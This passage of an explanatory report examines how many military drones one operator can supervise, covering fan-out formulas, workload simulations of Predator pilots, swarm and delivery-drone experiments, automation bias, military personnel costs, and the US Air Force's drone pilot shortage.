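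Money was one obstacle. The 2009 planners proposed to convert the last seven to ten control stations coming off the production line by September 2010, but only "if funded". At two lines per station, these would have covered 14 to 20 lines, but the projected savings required 25 stations. When a reporter asked Schwartz whether the service would embrace the automation that multi-aircraft control needed, he said it was a matter of what to install first. With troops "going through doors and windows", he said, "You put sensors on first." Better cameras, unlike a saving in pilots, helped those troops immediately.

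The control stations were another problem. Grace V. Jean, a reporter who visited Creech during the expansion, heard pilots complain that the stations were archaic and limited them even when they flew only one aircraft. Deptula concedes that the four-aircraft system was "neither elegant nor without problems".

The Air Force had also not settled how crews would use the system. In March 2011, six months after the planners' target date, McGrogan and Schneider wrote that the operations concept was "not formally defined". They described a prototype station with a second pilot's seat, so that an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft in an emergency or a fast-changing situation. This was a sensible precaution, but it could easily reduce or eliminate the saving in pilots. If the second seat were always occupied, a station with two aircraft would still have one pilot per aircraft, and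 a station with four would have one for every two. Saving more would require several stations to share an on-call pilot, with the risk that two of them might need that pilot at the same time.

#### What can only be inferred

The Air Force may have found an easier way to get pilots. In 2009 it was testing a training course for people who had never flown crewed aircraft, and the separate career field followed in 2010. At Norton's figure of $70,000 each, initial training for the 320 pilots in the savings table would cost about $22 million. The Air Force would also have to pay them every year, and they would count against its end strength. But it could train them without rebuilding control stations or changing how a crew fought.

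The pace of the war probably also worked against the idea. The 15th Reconnaissance Squadron gave itself about ten months to go from one aircraft per pilot to four, and demand for new lines soon outran the supply of trained crews. A commander who needed every qualified pilot on a mission that night would have had good reason to keep the method crews already knew.

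## How many aircraft one person can supervise

The Air Force's 2009 plans allowed one pilot to manage up to four aircraft. Whether a pilot could do so depended on how long each aircraft could go without attention and how long the pilot then had to spend on it. Researchers working on ground robots had already combined these two times into an estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage, called fan-out.

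### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance falls below a chosen standard. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the vehicle back up to that standard. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the basic formula:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

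Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 6 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 6 ÷ 2 + 1, or 4. After dealing with the first drone, the operator has 6 minutes before it needs help again, enough to spend 2 minutes on each of three others. The "plus one" is the first drone.

On this schedule, an operator with four drones is busy for all 8 minutes of every cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three drones would take up 75 per cent of the operator's time and two would take up 50 per cent, so by that standard the operator should have only two.

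Drones also don't need help in a convenient order. If two need it at once, one has to wait. A drone may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, and that delay can last from seconds to minutes. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of one minute reduces the fan-out in the example to 6 ÷ (2 + 1) + 1, or 3.

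Cummings and Mitchell present this as an upper limit, not a forecast of what an operator could do. A drone in a queue does not use any of the operator's time, so adding the wait to the interaction time is a penalty for letting the drone perform badly. The wait also depends on the number of drones, which is what the calculation is meant to find. More drones make longer queues, so a one-minute wait with three drones would probably be longer with six.

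To find out how much waiting mattered, researchers used a simulator in which one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, gave the commands to arm and fire. Operators who were too busy could ask to postpone an attack, and early requests were more likely to be approved. However, a delay at one target was likely to change the drone's arrival time at all the later ones.

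Including the time drones spend waiting for an operator cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, which would turn a prediction of 12 into 4. The main cause was operators failing to notice when a drone needed attention. In a highly automated version, where the computer acted unless the operator objected, the reduction was still 36 per cent. Faster controls would shorten the queue of drones waiting for attention but would not help operators notice problems.

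Both versions of the formula assume identical drones with independent tasks, but a drone circling a building needs far less attention than one following a car. Both also use average times, which can hide an hour of calm followed by ten minutes when the drone needs constant attention. Neglect time also depends on the chosen standard of acceptable performance, so a manager could lengthen it, and raise the fan-out, by lowering that standard.

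### A simulated Predator pilot

McGrogan and Schneider avoided the problem with averages by simulating a pilot's shift task by task in IMPRINT Pro, an Army Research Laboratory program that estimates mental workload. They took the tasks from official diagrams of Predator operations and from an earlier study in which researchers interviewed and observed crews.

The program rates each task from 0 to 7 for the demands it makes on different mental channels, such as vision, thought and fine hand movements. When tasks overlap, it sums their demands and adds a penalty for conflict between them. Messages reached the simulated pilot at random, but more often when the mission was busy. Three quarters came by chat and the rest by voice. In one case, three chat messages arrived together while the pilot was following events on the ground. The workload score was 105.8, of which 72.2 was the conflict penalty.

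In November 2010, ten experienced Predator pilots from an Air National Guard wing in Fargo, North Dakota, reviewed the model's task times, frequencies and difficulties. McGrogan and Schneider then revised the model. The pilots said that following a moving vehicle or watching over a firefight took all their attention, even with one aircraft, and that they had to pass some of their communications to the rest of the crew.

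McGrogan and Schneider set the threshold for workload saturation by simulating 12 hours of this kind of mission with one pilot and one aircraft. Workload stayed below 58.3 for 90 per cent of the time. They rounded this to 60, a figure that earlier models of workstation jobs had also used. The threshold therefore marks the hardest tenth of a hard mission, not a level at which pilots had been seen to start making mistakes.

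They then simulated shifts of two and a half to four hours with one to four aircraft. Every aircraft did routine surveillance in the quiet missions, while in the others one aircraft had an incident lasting about half an hour. The table shows the results alongside the pilot savings from their separate staffing simulation.

| Aircraft per pilot | Saving in pilots | Time above threshold, quiet mission | Time above threshold, one incident |
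|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 45% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 60% | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 21.5% | 29.3% |

Two aircraft were easy to manage when nothing happened. The pilot's workload barely reached the threshold, which was based on a hard single-aircraft mission, and the pilot had nothing to do for nearly 35 per cent of the shift. With four aircraft, the pilot was above the threshold for more than a fifth of the shift even when nothing happened, about twice the share in the single-aircraft mission.

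Tasks overlap more often as aircraft are added, and each further overlap adds more workload. In a run with three aircraft, workload was 54 when two of them needed the pilot at the same time and 131 when all three did. Two incidents at once were too much even for a pilot with two aircraft. When one aircraft was following events on the ground and the other had an emergency, workload never fell below the threshold.

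The percentages for whole shifts also understate how busy pilots were in the middle of a shift. A pilot takes over the aircraft one at a time, with a briefing on each, and hands them on in the same way. In one complex four-aircraft run, these changeovers took up 40 per cent of the shift, compared with 20 per cent for a pilot with one aircraft. Outside the changeovers, the four-aircraft pilot was above the threshold 36 per cent of the time.

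Communication caused most of the sharpest peaks in workload. When McGrogan and Schneider removed every message from a four-aircraft run, average workload fell by 23 points and the highest peak by 622. Sending the pilot fewer messages might therefore help more than improving the autopilot. But some of those messages contain analysts' observations, which a pilot needs before firing.

McGrogan and Schneider concluded that a pilot could manage three aircraft if every mission stayed quiet, but only two if one mission had a half-hour incident. A longer incident might make it hard to manage even two.

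The simulated pilot never put off a task, ignored a message or asked for help. Real pilots do all of these, so they would spend less time overloaded than the table suggests, but they would do some things late or not at all. The prototype control station also let sensor operators reposition aircraft on quiet missions, which could further reduce the pilot's workload. Other assumptions made the model underestimate the workload. The simulated pilot made no mistakes and spent no time checking on aircraft between tasks, although a pilot with more aircraft has more to check.

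### Smaller savings, more overload

The staffing simulation followed aircraft through launch, transit, quiet and eventful missions, emergencies and recovery, and counted the pilots they required. Going from one aircraft per pilot to two brings most of the saving in pilots without any overload on quiet missions. Going from three to four adds little to the saving but raises the share of time above the overload threshold on quiet missions from under 5 per cent to over 21 per cent. On these figures, two aircraft per pilot is a reasonable compromise, but four adds too much overload for the small extra saving.

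The column for quiet missions is the fairer one to compare with the savings, because the staffing simulation gave every eventful mission its own pilot. But an on-call pilot would have to take over the aircraft without the usual briefing because, as McGrogan and Schneider point out, an incident leaves no time for one. Until the handover, the original pilot would be in the situation described by the last column.

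### Experiments with people

In experiments, the maximum number of vehicles one person could control has ranged from one to more than a hundred. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews the early experiments and explains much of the variation. It divides the work into three layers: keeping the aircraft stable, navigating it, and managing the mission and its sensors. One person could control more vehicles when automation handled more of these layers.

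| Vehicles | What the person did | Number per person |
|---|---|---|
| Small surveillance drones | Navigated and worked the camera, with automated help | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Managed the mission with a decision aid | About 5 |
| Munitions that search for their own targets | Set high-level goals | Up to 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Managed the mission only | Up to 12 |

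The highest figure in the table comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain. Their operators could control up to 12 Tomahawks because the missiles flew and navigated themselves. The figure for search munitions is weaker evidence because it was based on the assumption that the munitions would detect targets and jointly select which one should attack. No munition in service could do that at the time.

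The estimate of five combat drones depended on the pace of the mission. Operators performed well with any of the decision aids when the workload was low, but their performance fell when it was high. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warned against comparing such numbers directly, because the experiments used different definitions of control and different levels of automation. The table does not show that a Predator pilot could fly 12 aircraft.

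Operators' performance also depended on how they shared decisions with the computer. The computer can either propose an action and wait for approval, or act unless the operator objects in time. Ruff and colleagues, whose work the review covers, tested both arrangements with up to four drones and found that people performed better and were more aware of the situation when they had to approve each action. But approving every action takes time, and in other experiments performance fell sharply as the workload rose when approval was required.

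Operators can approve a computer's proposal without checking it. Dunlap and colleagues had operators approve plans for four, six and eight combat drones, and chose four for their final design. The computer was usually right, and operators got used to accepting its proposals, a habit psychologists call automation bias. At higher levels of automation, they destroyed more things that were not targets. A fan-out estimate would not detect this bias, because an operator who approves everything immediately keeps all the drones busy.

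### A hundred robots and 76 delivery drones

Automation has since taken over much more of the flying and navigation. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested swarms of different kinds of robot at Army urban training sites in a programme called OFFSET. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) used the exercises to study the workload of the person in charge, who did not steer individual vehicles. Oregon State University, where Adams works, compares the job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

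Commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the last exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that their estimated workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time", and reports her saying that they completed their missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an exercise by another team in the programme, designed to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

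These trials are good evidence that one person can direct a very large swarm of real machines outdoors, in heat and wind. They provide less evidence about how closely the commander could follow any one vehicle. A few minutes of overload may do no harm while robots are moving into position, but an armed drone can find and attack a target in that time.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports on six pilots who supervise drones for Wing, a drone-delivery company. Each pilot worked two simulated one-hour shifts over the Dallas–Fort Worth area, with an average of about 29 drones in the air in the first shift and about 76 in the second. During each shift, crewed aircraft came near the drones and the weather turned bad. The researchers used heart rate, eye movements, voice and other measurements to estimate workload on a scale of 0 to 100, with overload starting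 at 60. The average was about 29 in both shifts and never came close to 60.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues also built a computer model of the job, using the same program as McGrogan and Schneider. The program's standard version adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone, which seemed wrong for drones that mostly need watching. The researchers replaced this with a formula in which each extra drone adds less than the one before:

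Workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone, *n* is the number of drones and *ln* is the natural logarithm. Increasing the fleet from 29 drones to 76 raises the result by only about 18 per cent. Even so, the model predicted an average workload of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger, around three times what the sensors indicated. The researchers had expected the model to overestimate workload, which they attributed to the program's limitations and the lack of accurate workload models for this kind of job.

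This is a reason to be cautious about the 2011 results, but it does not overturn them, because McGrogan and Schneider took their threshold from the model's own figures for one aircraft. If the model overstated every workload by the same proportion, the threshold would be too high by that proportion too, and the percentages would not change. The percentages would be too high only if the error grew with the number of aircraft, which could easily have happened because the model penalises overlapping tasks so heavily.

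The Wing pilots also had a much simpler job. The drones took orders, chose routes and delivered packages by themselves, and the pilots' main decision was whether to pause deliveries. The pilots spent most of their time watching a map for other aircraft. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance, but six people are too few to support that conclusion. All six supervised the larger fleet second, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of the extra drones.

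The pilots' clearest mistakes had little to do with fleet size. Fifty-two minutes into each shift, a new weather report appeared that should have led the pilot to pause deliveries. In the first shift, four of the six pilots had not noticed or reacted to it more than two minutes later, and three still gave the wrong answer when the researchers asked again after another three and a half minutes. The pilots did better in the second shift, probably because they had learned to watch for it. The change was easier to miss than it would be at work because the report was plain text on a slide.

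None of these pilots was overloaded, but Cummings and Mitchell had warned that people also lose track of a situation when they are bored or complacent. A low workload score does not rule that out.

The limit is much lower when the operator has to know what each drone is doing. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a headset display that shows drones moving around a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. Six professional pilots used it to supervise up to 15 drones in a simulated building inspection, and could fly one by hand while the others carried on automatically. The pilots kept a good understanding of the mission and its hazards with five to ten drones, but with more than ten they mostly reacted to alerts.

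### Flying the aircraft and judging the target

Most of these experiments measured how many vehicles a person could keep moving safely. Deciding whether the people in a video are a lawful target is a different job, and each Predator had other crew members to help the pilot with it. The 2011 limits therefore apply only to the pilot's share of the work. One person who both supervised the flying and checked the targets could probably handle fewer aircraft.

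*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied how well people can check drones' reports. Twenty-six university students watched recordings of simulated searches in which several drones reported what they had found and what they were doing about it. Some reports were wrong. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or verify all of them.

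The students used an early version of the display and could not control the drones, so trained operators might well do better. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang responded by showing a full explanation only when a drone had low confidence in its decision. That gives the operator less to read, but the operator will then scrutinize a high-confidence mistake less than a low-confidence decision that is correct.

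How many aircraft one person can properly supervise depends on how often the aircraft need a decision and how long each decision takes. Better flying software does not remove this limit. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but a person still approves the consequential actions.

The fan-out formula also applies to checking possible targets. Suppose each drone finds one possible target an hour and a careful check takes 5 minutes. The neglect time is 55 minutes and the interaction time is 5, so one person can handle 12 drones, or eight while staying under 70 per cent busy. A better autopilot changes neither the neglect time nor the interaction time. But if the operator spends only one minute on each check, the fan-out rises from 12 to 60. The formula has no term for the quality of the decision, so a hurried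 check counts as a fivefold gain in capacity.

An operator who spent 15 seconds on each check could check 240 drones an hour. Operators of American Patriot air-defence missiles had roughly 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice of target during the Iraq war, when the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often wrong, the operators had too little training, and nobody used the veto.

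## Personnel costs in volunteer forces as a reason to automate

The Air Force's 2009 plan for multi-aircraft control would have cut the number of people needed for a combat line by only about 3 per cent. Planners still kept looking for ways to use fewer people, partly because each person was becoming more expensive.

The economic argument starts with recruitment. To persuade people to join its armed forces, a country without conscription must offer roughly what they could earn elsewhere, plus something for the danger, the frequent moves and the months away from home. Some of this compensation is health care and pensions, which the government keeps paying for long after people leave. When civilian wages rise, military pay has to follow, so each service member costs more even if the job has not changed.

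Suppose a service spends $10 billion a year on 100,000 people. If the cost per person grows 3 per cent a year faster than inflation, the same force will cost $13.4 billion after ten years, and a budget of $10 billion will pay for only about 74,000 people. RAND's *Assessing the Implications of Policy Options for the Military Personnel Budget*, a study of the Air Force, names two ways to control the bill: employ fewer people or reduce the average cost of each. Holding down basic pay may require approval from Congress, so a service that needs savings quickly will probably cut posts.

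When a force cuts posts, the work still has to be done. Neither machines nor contractors count against end strength, and the money to buy machines comes from a different part of the budget. CSIS describes the theory that replacing labour with technology makes more sense as people become more expensive and technology becomes cheaper.

### How fast the cost rose

The United States ended its draft in 1973. By the 2024 budget request, the Pentagon's compensation cost per full-time service member was 184 per cent higher after inflation, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Military Compensation* (2023). Most of the increase came between 1999 and 2011, when the cost rose by 70 per cent. Congress granted large pay raises, increased the housing allowance until it covered all of a typical member's housing costs, and added health coverage for older military retirees.

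The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Rapid Growth in U.S. Military Personnel Costs* (2019) puts personnel costs at $88,000 per service member in 2001 and $125,000 in 2012. Pay and similar benefits account for about half of the increase. The Concord Coalition's *Compensation Costs Drove Defense Budget Growth* reports that the base defence budget, which excludes war spending, grew from $385 billion in 2000 to $502 billion in 2014, in 2014 dollars. Nearly half of that growth went to military compensation.

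Todd Harrison, who later wrote the CSIS brief on remotely crewed aircraft, calculated that personnel costs had been rising by 4.2 per cent a year. *Why People Cost*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his warning that at that rate they would consume the whole defence budget by 2039 if the budget stayed flat, though he did not expect the government to let that happen.

The cost per service member levelled off around 2010 and fell slightly between 2013 and 2021, while legal caps limited federal spending. CSIS put the average at $136,000 in 2021, according to Air Force Times' *Drastic changes to military pay benefits needed to meet rising personnel costs* (2021). That is 9 per cent above the Bipartisan Policy Center's figure for 2012, which is less than inflation over the period, although the two organisations may have counted different benefits.

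Personnel's share of the budget also fell as the force shrank, from 34 per cent in 1980 to 27 per cent in 2024, according to CBO. CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) lists $195 billion for the military personnel accounts out of a 2026 request of $961 billion, or 20 per cent. Part of the latest drop is probably due to a difference in definition, because those accounts exclude most health care for serving members. The total also included $113 billion from a special spending law passed in 2025, almost none of it for the personnel accounts. Without that money, the share was 23 per cent.

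Cost per person and personnel's share of the budget can move in opposite directions. A service that employs fewer people at higher pay may spend a smaller part of its budget on them and still be short of staff, so the share alone is a poor guide to how strongly a service will want to automate.

The record only partly supports the claim that volunteer forces must become more expensive. The US force had been all-volunteer for more than 20 years before its costs began to climb quickly. Between 1999 and 2011, the cost of a service member rose by 70 per cent, while the cost of a Pentagon civilian rose by 29 per cent. The Pentagon aims to set military pay at or above the 70th percentile of earnings for comparable civilians. By 2023 military pay was above the 90th percentile, yet the Pentagon still had trouble recruiting. Civilian wages set a minimum for military pay, but Congress chose to go well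 above it.

The size of the military pay raise is still undecided. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a White House proposal to raise basic pay by 7 per cent for junior members, 6 for the middle ranks and 5 for senior officers. The Senate Armed Services Committee preferred the 3.6 per cent that the usual wage formula would give. An official pay review found in 2025 that military pay was already "more than adequate" and that across-the-board raises were a "blunt and costly instrument" compared with targeted bonuses.

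### The cost of one post over a career

A post usually outlasts the people who fill it, so analysts estimate its annual cost by adding the year's pay and benefits to the money the government must set aside for later. The table gives CBO's 2023 figures for a median enlisted member, aged about 22, and a median officer, aged about 28, both with dependants.

| Annual cost | Enlisted member | Officer |
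|---|---|---|
| Pay, allowances and tax advantage | $67,100 | $119,800 |
| Health care and other benefits in kind | $19,800 | $19,800 |
| Pension and health care in retirement | $23,500 | $40,900 |
| Total | $110,400 | $180,500 |

The Pentagon makes the pension contribution every year, although most recruits will never serve the 20 years usually needed for a full pension. About a quarter of enlisted people in the Navy and Air Force stay that long, whereas almost 80 per cent of Marine recruits leave after one tour of about four years. The contribution spreads the cost of those who stay across everyone who serves. Initial training adds little to the annual cost of a drone pilot. At Norton's figure of $70,000, it comes to $7,000 a year for a pilot who serves ten years.

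The largest missing item is veterans' benefits, which another department pays for. *Accrual Accounting for Veterans' Benefits* (Woodward 2026), a CBO working paper, estimates that they would cost about $90,000 a year for each active-duty member if the government set the money aside during service. Adding that average would bring the officer's post to about $270,000 a year and the enlisted post to about $200,000. An Air Force planner comparing a pilot with software does not need to count the extra $90,000, because the saving would go to the other department's budget. The Pentagon therefore has less incentive to automate than the government as a whole would.

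If 200 people serve a combat line, with 14 pilots at the officer's rate and everyone else at the enlisted rate, the line costs about $23 million a year in compensation. Cutting the crew ratio from ten pilots to five would save $0.9 million, or 4 per cent. The 320 pilots that Deptula and Mathewson hoped to save in 2009 would be worth about $58 million a year, against a personnel budget of $195 billion. These savings are too small to explain the interest in multi-aircraft control, which owed more to the shortage of trained pilots.

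A service could also save up to $0.7 million per line by staffing the same ten pilot posts with enlisted operators. That is almost as much as it would save by removing five officers, and every aircraft would still have its own pilot. The actual saving would be smaller because an experienced operator would outrank the 22-year-old in the table. But the idea is practical, as CSIS points out that the Army already uses enlisted operators to fly its version of the Predator.

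### How officials used the argument

The clearest official statement of this argument is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It says that manpower costs were a large part of the defence budget and that tighter budgets would provide "a strong motivation" to get more out of unmanned systems with fewer people. The Board's task force had finished gathering information in October 2011, two months after Congress passed the law that capped spending. The report also notes that the Air Force had called staffing remotely piloted aircraft its most critical personnel problem.

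The Board suggested savings in three kinds of work. One operator could manage several vehicles if computers handled take-off, landing and navigation. Equipment that monitored its own condition would need fewer maintainers. Software could also help analysts, who made up about a third of the staff and were struggling to keep up with the data. Maintenance offered more scope for savings than piloting. In the 2015 breakdown of a combat line, cutting the 77 maintainers by a tenth would remove more people than halving the ten pilots in mission control.

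The Board wanted to free people "for more critical purposes", so it did not necessarily expect a smaller payroll. It also warned against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. New machines change who does what, who is responsible and what training people need. In the covering letter, the Board's chairman wrote that the true value of unmanned systems was in extending what people could do, and that they were not a direct replacement for people.

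The cost argument also appeared in the trade press, where Defense Media Network quoted a call to reduce the "prohibitively burdensome manpower requirements" of unmanned systems and supported it by citing a rise in military personnel spending from $74 billion in 2001 to $159 billion in 2012. Those totals appear to include inflation, which makes the growth per member look faster than it was.

### Cheaper by the hour

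CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compares three unmanned aircraft with six crewed aircraft that did similar surveillance work. The unmanned aircraft generally cost less to buy and less to operate per flying hour. They flew about twice as many hours a year, but the services lost them at a considerably higher rate.

CBO examined one pair in more detail: the Global Hawk and the P-8, a crewed US Navy patrol aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) quotes most of the figures below. The purchase cost per flying hour is the last row minus the operating cost.

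| | Global Hawk | P-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average purchase cost | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 |
| Operating cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Purchase cost per flying hour | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| Life-cycle cost per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |

Per flying hour, the Global Hawk costs 38 per cent less than the P-8 to operate but only 17 per cent less over its whole life, because its purchase cost, though lower, is spread over fewer hours. The figures imply that each Global Hawk flies about 14,500 hours over 15 years, and each P-8 about 24,800 hours over 42 years. The difference is partly due to crashes. The Air Force lost Global Hawks at a rate of 23 per million flying hours, while the Navy had not lost a P-8.

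The Global Hawk saves $11,200 in operating costs for each hour flown, but higher purchase costs offset $4,100 of that, more than a third. Anyone who looks only at operating budgets, which include most of the pay and maintenance, will overestimate the benefit of switching to unmanned aircraft.

CBO's comparison did not put a price on differences such as the P-8's ability to carry much more equipment than the Global Hawk. The P-8 was also fairly new, so its operating costs may rise as it ages. The figures do not separate labour from fuel and spare parts. They suggest that a government can save money by taking the crew out of an aircraft, but they do not show whether giving each pilot on the ground more aircraft would also save money.

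### Voters who pay less and risk less

In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley gives a different explanation for the preference for machines. In a democracy with unequal incomes, the typical voter earns less than the average and so pays less than an equal share of the taxes. Wealthier taxpayers therefore cover much of the cost of expensive equipment, while a military that relies on large numbers of soldiers needs ordinary voters and their children to do more of the fighting. This gives the typical voter good reason to favour a military with many machines and few soldiers.

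Caverley adds that such a military makes war cheaper for that voter, who may then support more wars, including those in which machines are a poor substitute for soldiers. His cases include the Vietnam War, in which the United States relied heavily on firepower against an insurgency.

According to the budget argument, planners automate because soldiers cost too much. Caverley argues that voters may prefer machines even when soldiers are the cheaper way to win, because somebody else pays for the machines. Rising defence spending would weaken the planners' motive but could strengthen the voters'. Caverley's theory explains the choice between soldiers and equipment better than it explains crew ratios, because few voters know whether a Reaper pilot in Nevada controls one aircraft or three, and their own risk is the same either way.

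### Too few young people

Some countries would be short of military personnel even without spending caps. Japan's all-volunteer Self-Defense Forces recruited only about half as many people as planned in fiscal 2023, although the government had just begun a very large increase in defence spending. Japan's 2022 defence plans left the authorised number of uniformed personnel at about 247,000 and made unmanned systems one of their main priorities.

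South Korea conscripts most of its young men. Its armed forces shrank from about 690,000 people in the early 2000s to 450,000 in 2025, according to the defence ministry. The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30 per cent between 2019 and 2025, to about 230,000. If all of them served the army's 18 months, the forces would have 345,000 conscripts at a time, and higher pay could not raise that number. The government plans to make up for some of the missing soldiers with drones and AI.

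Demography is only part of the explanation, because South Korea also shortened army service from 21 months to 18. At 21 months, the same 230,000 men would provide about 400,000 conscripts. The country could also draft women or hire more professionals, so its decision not to was partly political. Conscripts are also no longer very cheap, since a conscript sergeant's monthly pay rose from 216,000 won in 2017 to 1.5 million in 2025.

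### Other reasons to automate

Many countries with low-paid soldiers are very interested in automation, which suggests that high military wages are not its main cause. Israel drafts most of its young Jewish men and women and pays them little, but by the 1990s its industry had produced the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself. Iran and Russia also use conscripts, and both have built large numbers of attack drones that can fly to a programmed target with nobody steering them. Ukraine has turned to automation in wartime because it is short of soldiers.

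A conscript's pay understates what a country gives up, since the conscript could have been doing other work. The engineers and experienced operators who make drones useful are also much scarcer than ordinary recruits. These points preserve part of the economic argument, but they base it on scarcity in a broader sense rather than on the wage bill. Automation clearly does not depend on having expensive volunteers.

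A force would have other reasons to automate even if labour were free and unlimited. An enemy can jam the data link, and more pilots would not help an aircraft that can't receive their commands. The Defense Science Board warned in 2012 that American experience came mostly from places where nobody challenged US control of the air. A missile may also arrive before a person can respond. In its 2016 study of autonomy, the Board listed rapid decision-making and large volumes of data among the problems that autonomy could help with.

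The cost and scarcity of people are the most direct reason to raise the number of vehicles per operator. Danger to crews is a reason for a government to take the pilot out of the aircraft, but not to have a pilot who is already safe on the ground control four aircraft instead of one. Jamming and speed are reasons to put more decisions on board the vehicle, which may reduce human involvement regardless of how many operators are available.

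The timing suggests that a shortage of pilots, more than their cost, motivated the Air Force to automate. It tested its four-Predator station in 2005 and published its larger plan in 2009, when it was short of pilots but defence budgets were still growing. Budget caps came later, and the idea was not revived under them.

### Where the savings go

Automation also creates work. The squadron that had taught manual Reaper take-offs and landings grew after the Air Force automated them, and the drones' video needed more analysts.

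CSIS did not find the predicted saving in American surveillance. The military did not reduce the number of people on these missions as it bought more remotely piloted aircraft, because commanders used the new capacity as soon as it arrived. In 2016 General Herbert Carlisle, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, described commanders' demand as "insatiable". Each hour of flying needs fewer people, but the number of hours grows enough to cancel out the saving.

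Larger budgets do not necessarily produce larger forces. CSIS found that between 2016 and 2019 the US defence budget grew by 12.7 per cent after inflation, but the number of active-duty soldiers rose by only 1.9 per cent and the number of Air Force aircraft fell slightly. The extra money had gone to the rising costs of weapons and personnel.

In its 2027 budget request, the administration asks for 44,000 more service members and over $74 billion for drones and defences against them, the Dallas Express' *Behind Trump's FY2027 War Budget* reports. The Army alone would grow by 15,000 soldiers, to 469,000, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank. Hiring on this scale suggests that saving on soldiers is not the main reason for buying drones. The military could still be short of particular skills, because 15,000 new soldiers would not fill pilot vacancies in an Air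 Force squadron.

CSIS thinks the savings could be real for missions that involve little peacetime work. The military could keep some of the vehicles for these missions in storage, train their operators on simulators and assign the units to part-time reservists. It could do much less of this with armed surveillance drones, because commanders want them in the air every day.

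## The pilot shortage of 2014 to 2017 and what followed

From 2014 to 2017 the US Air Force openly admitted that it had too few pilots for the combat lines it had to fly. If a shortage of pilots leads a service to give each one more aircraft, the effect should have appeared in those years.

The Air Force had taken on more lines than some of its leaders wanted. In 2010 the Secretary of Defense told it to pay for enough people to fly 65 lines by fiscal 2013 and to prepare for more. In September 2013 General Mike Hostage, then head of Air Combat Command, which has most of the drone squadrons, said he was trying to talk the Pentagon out of the 65 lines. He told reporters that this was "not the force structure we need or can afford", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *End of 65 Caps* (2013). He also called the Predator and Reaper "useless" against an enemy with modern air defences, because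 they would quickly be shot down.

Commanders in the field wanted more lines. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, who held Deptula's old job as the Air Force's intelligence chief, told the Defense Writers Group (2015) that in about 2005, five lines supplied 56 per cent of the video that American commanders in the Middle East asked for. By October 2015, 61 lines supplied only about 25 per cent. On those figures, the commanders wanted about nine lines in 2005 and more than 240 ten years later. Otto added that the requests were unconstrained, meaning commanders asked for whatever they thought they could use. The Air Force could never have trained enough pilots to meet those requests.

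### Why the shortage got worse

The 2008 study behind the crew ratio of ten covered only Predator squadrons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had thought ten was too high, and the study recommended nine, but the Air Force kept ten and also used it for the Reaper. According to GAO's 2014 review, the study left out tasks including launching and landing the aircraft, evaluating flight safety and providing the commander's support staff.

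Squadrons rarely had 10 pilots per line. They usually had 7 to 8.5, and at times only 6. To keep a line flying around the clock, each pilot would have to fly 876 hours a year with 10 pilots, 1,251 with 7, and 1,460 with 6.

When a regional commander asked for more coverage than the crews could provide, the Air Force could not simply refuse, but it could object to the Joint Staff, the Pentagon office that settles such disputes. Air Force officials told GAO that the Joint Staff had overruled some of these objections even though crew ratios might fall further. The Air Force also had no minimum crew ratio, so it could not point to a level below which flying became too risky.

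The 65 lines needed 650 pilots at the official ratio. Counting commanders, instructors and headquarters staff, the Air Force put its total need at 1,600 to 1,650. In December 2013 it had 1,366, or 85 per cent of the lower figure. About 42 per cent of these pilots had trained for crewed aircraft and were supposed to stay for only one assignment, though some had already flown drones for more than six years. The service had hoped to recruit 179 new drone pilots in fiscal 2013 but recruited 110.

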